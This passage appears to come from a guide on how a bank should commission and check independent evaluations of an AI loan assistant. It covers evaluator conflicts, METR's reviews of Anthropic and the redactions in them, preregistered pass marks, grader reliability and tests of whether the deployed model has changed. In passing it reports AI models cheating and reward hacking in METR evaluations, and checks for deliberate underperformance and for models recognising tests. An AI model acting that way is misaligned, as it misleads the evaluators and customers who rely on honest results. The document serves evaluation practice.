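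The shortage of independent experts applies to frontier models, and the bank should not accept it as an excuse for a conflicted evaluator on the loan questions. Many people understand consumer lending and can score an answer about an early-repayment fee without a career in AI. For these questions, the bank can insist on an evaluator who owns no shares in the developer, has not recently worked for it and does no other business with it. If the bank needs a specialist to examine the underlying model, it may have to accept someone with ties. It should then ask for the ties to be disclosed and for a second person to join the work, as METR did with the job offer.

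### What each kind of access reveals

An evaluator with too little access can miss a dangerous ability or overestimate a harmless one. The EU's code of practice calls for appropriate access but does not specify what that means in practice, so the bank has to decide how much to give. Each additional kind of access lets the evaluator address a different doubt about the loan assistant.

| Access | What the evaluator could find | What it could still miss |
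|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | How often the answers contain a material error | Why the errors occur; whether customers get the same version |
| Reasoning traces | A correct fee that came from a wrong calculation; signs that the assistant recognised a test | Anything that never appears in the written steps |
| Model internals | Knowledge or abilities that the answers do not show | Faults in the price lists and the software around the model |
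| Company records | Customer complaints, earlier test results, changes to the instructions | Events that nobody recorded |
| Staff interviews | Known weak spots and abandoned tests | Whatever the staff do not know or prefer not to mention |

Query-only access is enough to measure an error rate, so it is very useful for checking the bank's main claim. It is more limited when the evaluator has to explain that rate. Suppose the assistant gives the right fee for 480 loans because all of them fall under last year's fee schedule. Its results would look excellent until the bank introduced a new schedule.

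Reasoning traces have already changed what evaluators conclude about large models. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. From the scores alone, METR would have found it much harder to tell a weak model from one that was holding back, or an honest success from a shortcut.

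A model's internals are its weights, the numbers set during training, and the intermediate calculations that produce each word. An evaluator with access to them can look for signs that the model distinguishes a test from real use, even if its text doesn't show this. The evaluator can also retrain a copy to stop refusing requests, then test what it can do. The loan assistant's developer may be unable to offer this access, because it probably rents the underlying model from another company, but the bank doesn't need it for a question about fees. Secure hardware may one day let outsiders examine secret weights without taking a copy.

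Company records are often more useful to an evaluator than access to the model. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with the help of non-public material and examined a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that its model could not automate research. The survey summary had counted a missing response as a negative one, an error that querying the model would not have uncovered. METR also thought that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about risk. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, although METR agreed with the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests.

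Interviews can help an evaluator decide what to investigate, but they are weak evidence. In the GPT-5 evaluation, OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, but METR had to trust those answers to some degree. At Anthropic in 2026, one researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI assistance they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the company's faster progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports both remarks and informal polls in which staff said, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its own estimate was that the company's models were improving about twice as fast.

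### What METR saw at Anthropic

That estimate comes from one of the most open evaluations that any AI company has allowed. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's safety claims since at least 2025, when it read both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six people from METR received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, commented that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. (Hugging Face is itself in early discussions with Anthropic about work as an evaluator.)

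METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw scores for unreleased models, although Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic did not pay for the work but supplied free tokens.

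METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and a grader can tell whether the model reached it. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR would not have been surprised by a pace near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The quantitative evidence is a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models or statistical assumptions. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or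 because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was more confident in ruling out faster growth in the computing power used for training as an alternative explanation. An outsider who could test only the public models could hardly have ruled this out, because companies seldom publish how much computing power they use for training.

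METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. The bank might face a smaller version of this problem if a developer agreed to a review of customer complaints and then withdrew the complaints file. Such a refusal does not prove that the result would have been bad, but readers need to know about it because a report can only contain findings on questions the developer allowed the evaluator to investigate.

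### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. The report opens with such a disclosure. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them.

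The missing material included estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were also commercially sensitive.

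The reason for the redactions is plausible, because a list of the obstacles slowing down a leading AI company, with forecasts of when they will disappear, would interest every competitor. It is also convenient for the company, because outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects a research method or hides something embarrassing. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. According to Bot Mutiny, it added that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

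Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that outsiders may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their scientific judgement as well. Cotra argued that if evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can see which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. An evaluator that publishes only a verdict cannot show that it investigated well. Cotra also saw a benefit in competitors learning from one another's published safety practices. Anthropic made its redactions to stop competitors learning about research progress, not safety, but the two may be difficult to separate in a study of how fast AI research is moving.

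An outsider can still conclude a fair amount. A team with unusual access and no fee from Anthropic mostly came to believe that the speed-up was about twofold. The published range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows that the benchmark evidence would support a much smaller figure. METR marked where unpublished evidence mattered, so readers can tell which conclusions they have to take on METR's word. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which makes it less likely that METR badly misread the internal data, though the figure could still be too high or too low. It is hard to say which answer Anthropic would have preferred, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and rapid progress may please investors but alarm regulators.

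Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further on the same public evidence and judged that Anthropic had already crossed its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted report.

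That reading depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the fastest earlier rate was 20% higher than the average in METR's baseline, a speed-up of 1.9 falls to about 1.6, which is below the threshold if only observed progress counts. The word "expects" makes the threshold easier to reach. Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall pace rather than what it had observed from current models.

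### The August risk report

METR's access also allowed it to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

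Brinsa reports that METR calculated from the private figures that the speed-up on one leading indicator was 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the company's public wording, "less than two". The public statement was not false, but it placed the company below the threshold in its safety policy when the company's own uncertainty range included values on both sides.

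In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The doubt about the threshold appeared only in the private version of the Risk Report, so someone who read only the public version could not have made this criticism.

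The loan report could mislead in the same way, because "below the 2% limit" describes both 1 error in 500 answers and 9 errors in 500. The bank should ask for the number of errors, the scorers' doubts and any draft in which the evaluator described the result differently.

A second METR review, of the August report's section on misaligned behaviour by AI systems, came out under weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. After Anthropic commented, they made small changes to wording and method but none to their conclusions. Anthropic redacted nothing from this October review, but it removed most of the key evidence from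 the November one, over which it had less power. The bank should therefore ask how a developer has used its rights over a review, as well as what those rights are.

### What the bank should require its evaluator to disclose

The bank is in a better position than the public was with METR's report, because it can sign a confidentiality agreement and read the full version, including the developer's secrets. If the developer refuses even under those terms, the bank should ask it what the bank's risk officers would learn that a competitor could use.

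Some material should stay private for good reasons. The Canadian AI Safety Institute favours maximum transparency but would withhold sensitive items such as cyberattack datasets and methods for breaking safeguards, according to a summary by UK AISI. The bank would also want to keep its 500 questions out of circulation so that it can use them again. For everything else, the evaluator should sign a statement that covers these points:

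- **Selection.** Who chose the evaluator, which other firms the developer approached, and whether anyone else has tested this assistant in the past two years.
- **Money.** The fee, who pays it and when; any free tokens, software or equipment; and the share of the evaluator's annual income that comes from the developer.
- **Future work.** Any contract with the developer that is signed, under negotiation or promised.
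- **Personal ties.** Shares, jobs at the developer in the past two years, job talks and close relationships, for everyone who designed, ran or scored the test, together with what the evaluator did about each.
- **Control of the method.** Who chose the questions, the rubric and the scoring method, and what the developer asked to change.
- **Access.** What the evaluator requested, what it received, what the developer refused, and any check that the parties dropped after work began.
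- **Publication.** Whether the developer could comment on, delay, redact or veto the report; which of these rights it used; and what changed between the draft it saw and the final text.
- **Redactions.** The general nature of anything missing and whether a conclusion depends on it.

For the last item, the bank can borrow wording from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers work with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. An evaluator that cannot make this statement about all of its conclusions should list the exceptions.

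Only some conflicts of interest should disqualify an evaluator. An evaluator with a former colleague at the developer is acceptable if someone else checks the borderline scores. A fee that depends on a pass should disqualify it. So should letting the developer block reports without the bank's knowledge, because extra scoring would not reveal reports the bank never received. The evaluator should disclose all of this before the test begins and update its disclosures when it delivers the result, because it may receive job offers or new contracts in between.

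## Fixing the rubric and the pass mark before the test

An evaluator with no ties to the developer still has to decide what counts as an error and how many errors are too many. If it makes these decisions after reading the answers, it can often reach whichever verdict it prefers, sometimes by changing only the pass mark.

### One result, two verdicts

If the bank compares the observed error rate with its 2% limit, the assistant passes comfortably with 6 errors in 500 answers (1.2%). But the 500 questions are only a sample of what customers will ask, and the assistant may have been lucky with them. An upper confidence bound allows for luck, and here the one-sided 95% bound is about 2.4%. If the assistant's true error rate were that high, an evaluator would find 6 errors or fewer in only about one test in twenty. A cautious bank could require this bound, rather than the observed rate, to be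 under 2%, in which case the same assistant would fail.

| Material errors in 500 answers | Observed rate | One-sided 95% upper bound | Rule A: observed rate at most 2% | Rule B: upper bound under 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.8% | Pass | Pass |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.1% | Pass | Fail |
| 6 | 1.2% | 2.4% | Pass | Fail |
| 10 | 2.0% | 3.4% | Pass | Fail |
| 11 | 2.2% | 3.6% | Fail | Fail |

Both rules are reasonable, but they guard against different mistakes. Under rule A, an assistant with a true error rate of 3% would pass about 11% of the time. Under rule B, it would pass less than once in a thousand tests, but an assistant with a true error rate of 1%, half the limit, would fail 56% of the time. If the test were expanded to 2,000 questions, rule B would allow 29 errors, and an assistant with a 1% error rate would pass about 98% of the time. So the bank needs to choose its rule before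 it decides how many questions to pay for.

Rules like B are already in use. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what language models leave out of medical answers, registered one hypothesis that depended on the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. In the loan assistant example, a developer who has just seen 6 errors would argue for rule A and a cautious risk officer would argue for rule B, and each could cite a textbook in support. The bank can choose between the rules fairly only before anyone knows the error count.

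### What the plan has to settle

The pass mark is one of several choices that can change the verdict. A plan for the loan assistant might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | This version of the assistant gives a materially wrong answer to fewer than 2% of customers' loan questions |
| Choice of cases | 500 questions, drawn at random from last quarter's customer messages |
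| Rubric | Version 1.0, with a definition of "material error" and scored examples |
| Grader | A named model in an exact version, with its full grading prompt; people check every answer it flags and 100 that it does not |
| Number of runs | One run, with one answer per question |
| Exclusions | None after the run starts; a blank answer counts as an error |
| Decision rule | Rule B, so at most 4 errors |

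The entry on exclusions can change the result. Suppose the assistant returns 5 blank answers in addition to the 6 wrong ones. If the evaluator drops the blanks, the error rate is 6 in 495, still 1.2%. If the evaluator counts them as errors, the rate is 11 in 500, and the assistant fails even under rule A. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) offers a template that covers this. Researchers define an invalid output in advance and state what they will do with it, for example rerun it once with identical settings and then drop it. They also set the share of invalid outputs at which they will abandon a model.

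The number of runs matters at least as much. An assistant with a true error rate of 2.4% should fail, but it would have about a 34% chance of passing rule A on a single set of 500 questions. If the evaluator could try three separate sets and report the best one, that chance would rise to about 72%.

Written criteria are also easy to reword. For this reason, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed its predictions, the pass criteria for every stage, the exact prompts, the scripts that judge the responses and the number of trials (five per model) before data collection began.

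Official guidance also supports this order. NIST's voluntary draft guide AI 800-2, written mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI, covers objectives and the choice of tests in the first of its three parts, before running the tests and analysing the results. The International Network, which built on that draft, calls preregistration best practice. By its definition, evaluators write, review and approve both the experiments and a draft report of the results before they start setting up the model. An early draft would suit the bank, because the two sides could agree on one closing sentence for a pass and another for a fail, leaving only the numbers blank.

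*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) turns this advice into a six-phase procedure. Evaluators deposit their plan in a time-stamped repository at the end of the third phase, before they collect data, and explain every departure from it in the final report. The plan may stay private. Carro and colleagues suggest that the protocol could supply the requirements for an evaluation contract, which is how the bank would probably use it. They also report that the UK's AI Security Institute uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations.

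### Evidence from clinical trials

Medicine has much longer experience with fixing criteria in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had publicly registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

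Without a declared main outcome, researchers can measure several things and lead with whichever improved. Had they not declared one, 12 of the 25 later trials could have done this, because they found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Kaplan and Irvin think the later trials might have looked much like the earlier ones without registration.

They do not claim that registration caused the drop. The share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo hardly changed, so tougher comparisons probably don't explain the drop. But ordinary heart care kept improving, which makes it harder for any new treatment to show a benefit, and other, unmeasured things may have changed around 2000.

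Studies with other designs have more mixed results. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, compared trials of the same treatments. Trials not registered in advance tended to show larger benefits, with odds ratios about 19% more favourable, but the 95% confidence interval just included no difference. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable results in 89% of unregistered trials and 64% of registered ones. In cancer research, however, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new drugs were just as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug. Registration probably reduces flattering results, though by less than the fall from 57% to 8% suggests.

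Late registration may explain part of the weakness. Researchers had registered 225 of the 322 trials that Dechartres and colleagues collected, but they registered only 74 of those before the trial started or within a month afterwards. They registered 54 after they had finished collecting data on the main outcome. Registered plans can also change, and *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* links later changes of the main outcome to statistically significant results. An AI evaluator could also register its plan late or change it afterwards, so the bank needs a registration date it can trust and a record of every change.

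### Proving when the evaluator wrote the plan

If an evaluator writes in June that it fixed the rule in March, the bank has only the evaluator's word for the date. Publishing a hash of the rule does not solve this. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), which compares ways of instructing a language model, prints the hash of a plan that its authors froze at 09:16 UTC on 26 October 2026. The authors acknowledge that only their private repository records the time, so a reader can check a copy of the plan against the hash but cannot check when it was frozen.

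If the bank is the only reader, the evaluator can simply send it the plan before the test, and the bank's own mail server will record when it arrived. A regulator or a second bank may want evidence that does not depend on either party. For them, and for plans that must stay secret until the end, the evaluator can take these steps:

1. Write the plan in a standard form, with a fixed order of entries and fixed spacing, because one extra space would change the hash.
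2. Add a long random value, so that nobody can find a secret plan by hashing likely versions of it. A value of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, far too many to try.
3. Hash the plan and the random value together, and give the hash to the bank.
4. Send the same hash to an independent timestamping authority, which adds the date and time and signs the combination. The authority never sees the plan.
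5. After the test, hand over the plan, the random value and the signed timestamp. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and check the authority's signature.

A dishonest evaluator could timestamp two plans, one with rule A and one with rule B, and later reveal the convenient one. The bank can prevent this by accepting exactly one hash before the test begins.

A harder problem is that a timestamp proves only that the plan existed by a certain date, not that the test came afterwards. The evaluator could run the 500 questions on Monday, write a rule on Tuesday that fits the answers, have it timestamped on Wednesday and claim to have run the test on Thursday. Thomas and colleagues argue that this is a particular weakness of preregistration with language models. In a traditional study, the data do not exist when the researcher commits to a plan, but anyone can query a released model at any time.

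Their remedy is to commit to a procedure and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. To test this, they imagined a researcher who uses a language model to label data and keeps changing the prompt until the labels support the desired conclusion. In one task, models had to say whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by people or by AI. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so a finding that many were AI-written had to be false. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and noted which produced a false finding. When they moved such a combination to the next model released, the false finding disappeared in about 73% of cases, both in this task and in one about food diaries. In the part of the experiment they had preregistered, 6 of 7 manipulations failed on the new model.

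An evaluator could manipulate a model grader in the same way, by trying eleven grading prompts on the assistant's answers and keeping the most lenient. The bank wants to know about this assistant, so it cannot wait for the developer's next one, but it can draw the 500 questions after it has received the hash. The evaluator then cannot have shaped the plan around the answers. As a further deterrent, Carro and colleagues suggest letting an outside reviewer demand changes to the plan. An evaluator that had secretly run the test already would then have to change a rule it had fitted to the results.

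### PRML, a format for dated pass marks

PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is a small open project that automates much of this. C. Öztürk created the format, and a program called falsify implements it. According to its documentation, the evaluator fills in a short file with the metric, the threshold, the direction of the comparison, a hash of the test data and the seed (a number that makes random choices repeatable). The program puts the file into standard form and hashes it. It can also obtain an independent timestamp and an entry in a transparency log, a public record that exposes later changes. A "sealed" option publishes only the hash and the timestamps.

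After the test, the evaluator enters the observed score and the program returns "pass", "fail" or "tampered". In the documentation's example, someone lowers a locked threshold from 0.85 to 0.80. The score of 0.934 would have passed under either threshold, but the program still reports tampering because the file no longer matches its hash.

Öztürk acknowledges that a PRML receipt shows that the file existed no later than the timestamp and whether a later copy is identical. It does not show that the test ran after that time, that the threshold was sensible, or that the reported score is true, since whoever ran the test types in the score.

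Hardly anyone uses PRML so far. The project has versions in four programming languages, but no outsider has written one. Öztürk also used the format to set a public target for the project itself of at least three outside contributors within 14 days. None came, and the project published the failure. The project's test of SynthID-Text, an open-source watermark for AI-written text, is a more useful demonstration. The project fixed six pass marks on 11 October 2026, before the main run, and then reported that 8 of 12 outcomes met them. Without the dated pass marks, a reader could not have known that the other four had failed.

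Öztürk also tried to measure how often evaluators disclose a pass mark. According to the AI Verify Foundation, companies in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox put their generative AI applications through up to three months of technical testing and produce a case study or report. The programme asks them in writing to publish the thresholds they use to interpret results. Öztürk read the 29 published case studies and could work out the rule separating good results from bad ones in only 3.

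Öztürk, who made the count, has a product to promote, but published the classification of each document so that others can dispute it. Some of the other 26 companies may have agreed a rule privately, and the three visible rules may have been written after the tests, so the count does not show how many companies fixed their criteria in advance. According to the falsify documentation, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting format for AI evaluations, found its preregistration field empty for all 635 benchmarks it covered.

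### Criteria that scorers discover by reading answers

The main objection to fixing the rubric and pass mark before the test is that people often do not know what they care about until they have read some answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine practitioners who used language models at work. They judged how well a model extracted names and other entities from tweets, using a tool that turned their criteria into automatic checks.

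Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and also reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, both wanted to require only that most of them were. Another participant could not decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

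Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift and concluded that people cannot fully determine the criteria until they have judged some outputs. They doubted that more time would fix it, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs the model produced. They compared the situation to a court of law, where new cases raise new questions, and to teachers revising a marking scheme as they find common mistakes.

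The models in that study are long out of date, but people still have this difficulty. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for improving automatic scoring, criticises software that makes users state their criteria upfront, because unusual cases keep turning up. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that some themes in people's criteria became less prominent once they had seen outputs, perhaps because concrete examples narrowed their attention. The paper asks whether participants whose criteria drifted were learning what mattered or only reacting to the outputs in front of them.

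The proper-noun rule illustrates the doubt. The participants may have realized that "every" was too strict for any practical purpose, or they may have lowered their standard because the model kept breaking the rule. A buyer of the system needs to know which happened, but can't tell from a report that contains only the final rule.

The objection does defeat one version of preregistration, in which an evaluator writes a rubric once and never revises it. It is weaker for loan questions than for open-ended writing, because the bank already knows that a wrong early-repayment fee is an error. The rubric will still miss some cases, such as an answer that gives an outdated interest rate with a warning.

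### Refining on pilot questions

In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network accepts that evaluators may need to use early outputs to refine a rubric for open-ended answers. It asks them to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. It also tells them to adjust their prompts and settings on separate data from that used for the reported score, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, with no overlap.

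The same separation would work for rubrics, but those proportions would leave the bank too few questions for its final test. If the evaluator set aside only 100 of the 500 questions for the final evaluation, even a perfect score would leave an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate, so the assistant could never pass rule B. Even with no errors, it would need at least 149 answers to pass. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. The bank should therefore keep all 500 questions for the final test and write separate ones for the pilot.

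The pilot questions don't need to be typical, because their score will not count. With an error rate near 1%, a hundred ordinary questions would produce about one error, far too few to test a rubric. The evaluator can instead choose awkward questions, add answers from older or weaker assistants, and insert some borderline mistakes. Two lending specialists then score the answers separately, compare their disagreements and rewrite the rubric until they mostly agree. After that, the evaluator freezes the rubric as version 1.0, timestamps the plan and receives the 500 fresh questions.

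### Amendments after the freeze

A pilot will not catch everything, and a late change is sometimes justified. METR was right to lower its estimate for GPT-5.4 after reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking. The bank needs to see the change and how it affected the result.

The physics literacy study leaves a registered file unedited when a flaw is found in it after experiments have run. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how scoring rules affect rankings, keeps a ledger that timestamps every change after the freeze. It also discloses that three of the training runs in one experiment took place before the freeze and that ten more were added afterwards. The International Network suggests numbering versions to distinguish a significant change of design from a minor adjustment or a bug fix.

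*IatroBench* shows how to report a change that matters. The original plan was to leave out empty outputs and average scores within each scenario. The actual analysis scored individual responses and gave GPT-5.2's empty outputs a score of 4. A table compares the plan with the actual analysis and includes the result under the original rule, so readers who distrust the new rule can use the old one. Under the original rule, the hypothesis held for five of six models but not for GPT-5.2.

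The loan evaluator can do the same. If it stops treating outdated fees as material, and the count falls from 13 under version 1.0 to 6 under version 1.1, the report should give both rates (2.6% and 1.2%), the date of the change, the reason for it and the name of the person who approved it. The plan can also state that version 1.0 decides the verdict unless the bank accepts the amendment in writing.

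The evaluator must apply the new version to all 500 answers. If it reconsiders only the 13 it marked as errors, the count can fall but not rise. When an amendment turns a fail into a pass, as it would here under rule A, the bank has good reason to ask for another set of fresh questions, because version 1.1 was written in response to these answers and they are a poor test of it.

### Faulty rubrics and changed graders

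Freezing a rubric achieves little if the grader ignores it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested for this by reversing the meaning of each scoring criterion for 1,000 health conversations while keeping the answers fixed. A grader that followed the rubric should have reversed its verdict every time. The grader did so for only 16.8% of the answers written by one model, Gemma, and 32.2% of those written by another, Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been poor despite a manual check, but that is unlikely to explain so large a failure. The bank's evaluator could run the same test during the pilot by telling the grader to treat the correct fee as an error and checking whether its verdicts change.

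Graders also raise false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports on the automatic checks at MagicSchool, a company that provides AI for education. Even after a revision, only about half of the 10 answers that the mathematics check flagged contained a real error. If the loan grader were that unreliable, 6 flagged answers might include only 3 real errors. People can correct false alarms by reading every flagged answer, but to find errors the grader missed, they also have to read a sample of the unflagged answers.

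MagicSchool's revision changed the rubrics and replaced a single grader with a panel, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. An evaluator that has to change both should change one at a time and rescore the same answers after each step.

Sometimes the grader changes without the evaluator deciding to change it, for instance when a provider updates the model behind it. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell such a change from a change in the system under test. The paper alters the grading in two ways, by substituting a smaller model with the same prompt and by giving the same model a stricter prompt. Either could shift the scores of a system that had not changed.

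The bank's evaluator can guard against this by having the grader score the pilot answers, which people have already scored, once before the main run and once after it. Because those answers are fixed, a clear shift in their scores suggests a change in the grader rather than the assistant. The plan should also name a replacement in case the provider withdraws the grader partway through. The replacement would score all 500 answers, so that one standard applies to the whole test, and the report would also include the scores the original grader had already given.

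## Tying the result to the system in use

A frozen rubric and pass mark give a fair score to whichever system answered the questions, but the bank still has to establish that its customers will get that same system.

### What a product name leaves out

The software behind a fixed name can change without notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 online model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, about one per service every 14 months. The rate varied a lot between providers, and the 19 OpenAI services showed no changes. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

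*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) reports that on 29 January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different Mistral model with twice as many parameters. Anyone who had tested the service in December then had results for a model they were no longer using. A system can also change while its model stays the same. In 2025, the version of xAI's Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with altered instructions on three occasions. In the same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

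The signed statement in which the developer identifies the loan assistant therefore has to cover every part that can change its answers:

| Part | What identifies it |
|---|---|
| Model | A hash of the files that hold its weights, or the provider's dated version name if the developer rents the model |
| System prompt | The full text of the standing instructions that precede every conversation |
| Tools and data | The software the assistant can call, its permissions, and the price lists it consults |
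| Safeguards | The filters that screen questions and answers, with their versions and thresholds |
| Reasoning setting | How much work the model may do before it answers, along with the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how much the wording varies |
| Serving software | The program and hardware that run the model, and the numerical precision of the weights |

The last row is easy to overlook. Providers can cut costs by storing a model's weights at lower precision, a technique called quantization. The model keeps its name but may answer some questions differently.

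### What the bank can hash and what it must infer

The developer can put this list into a file, called a manifest, with a hash for each item. It then hashes the manifest and gives the bank the result, which covers every item, including the fees in the price list. Weights are also files, so a developer that holds them can hash them in the same way. If the model's weights are public, the bank can download them and check the hash itself.

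The developer of the loan assistant probably rents its model from a provider, in which case neither the developer nor the bank can hash the weights. They have only a version name and the provider's assurance that it identifies the model in use. A name that includes a date is better than a general one, because providers often point a general name at their newest release.

A correct hash identifies only a file, so the developer could hash one set of weights and use another to answer customers. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that authenticity requires the evaluation to use the same code and weights as deployment, which secure hardware could attest. Without such hardware, the bank has to infer which system it is using from the answers it gets.

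### How a statistical identity test works

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so two different answers do not prove that two models wrote them. An identity test compares how often each kind of answer comes up:

1. The evaluator chooses a set of prompts, separate from the 500 test questions.
2. During the evaluation, it sends each prompt several times to the system under test and saves the answers as a reference.
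3. After launch, the bank sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the system that customers use.
4. Software measures how far apart the two sets of answers are.
5. The software mixes all the answers together, deals them at random into two groups and measures the gap again. It repeats this perhaps a thousand times to learn how large a gap chance alone produces.
6. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the bank treats the systems as different. This sets the false-alarm rate at 5%.

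Suppose the bank asks ten times whether a customer can repay a certain loan early without a fee. In the reference, 9 of the 10 answers begin with "Yes", but after launch only 3 do. Randomly shuffling those 20 answers between the two sets produces a gap at least that large about 2% of the time, so the bank would conclude that something has changed.

The false-alarm rate needs more care when the bank repeats the test. If the bank tests weekly with a 5% false-alarm rate, a system that never changed would have about a 93% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year. The bank can choose a stricter threshold or run a second test before it complains to the developer.

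*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned this idea into a practical check that cost less than a dollar per run. The test measures the gap between two answers by comparing them position by position. With about 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, it detected models that had been quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical mark) at a median rate of 77.4%. It caught complete swaps almost every time, although the rate fell to about 75% for some pairs within Meta's Llama family. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had published.

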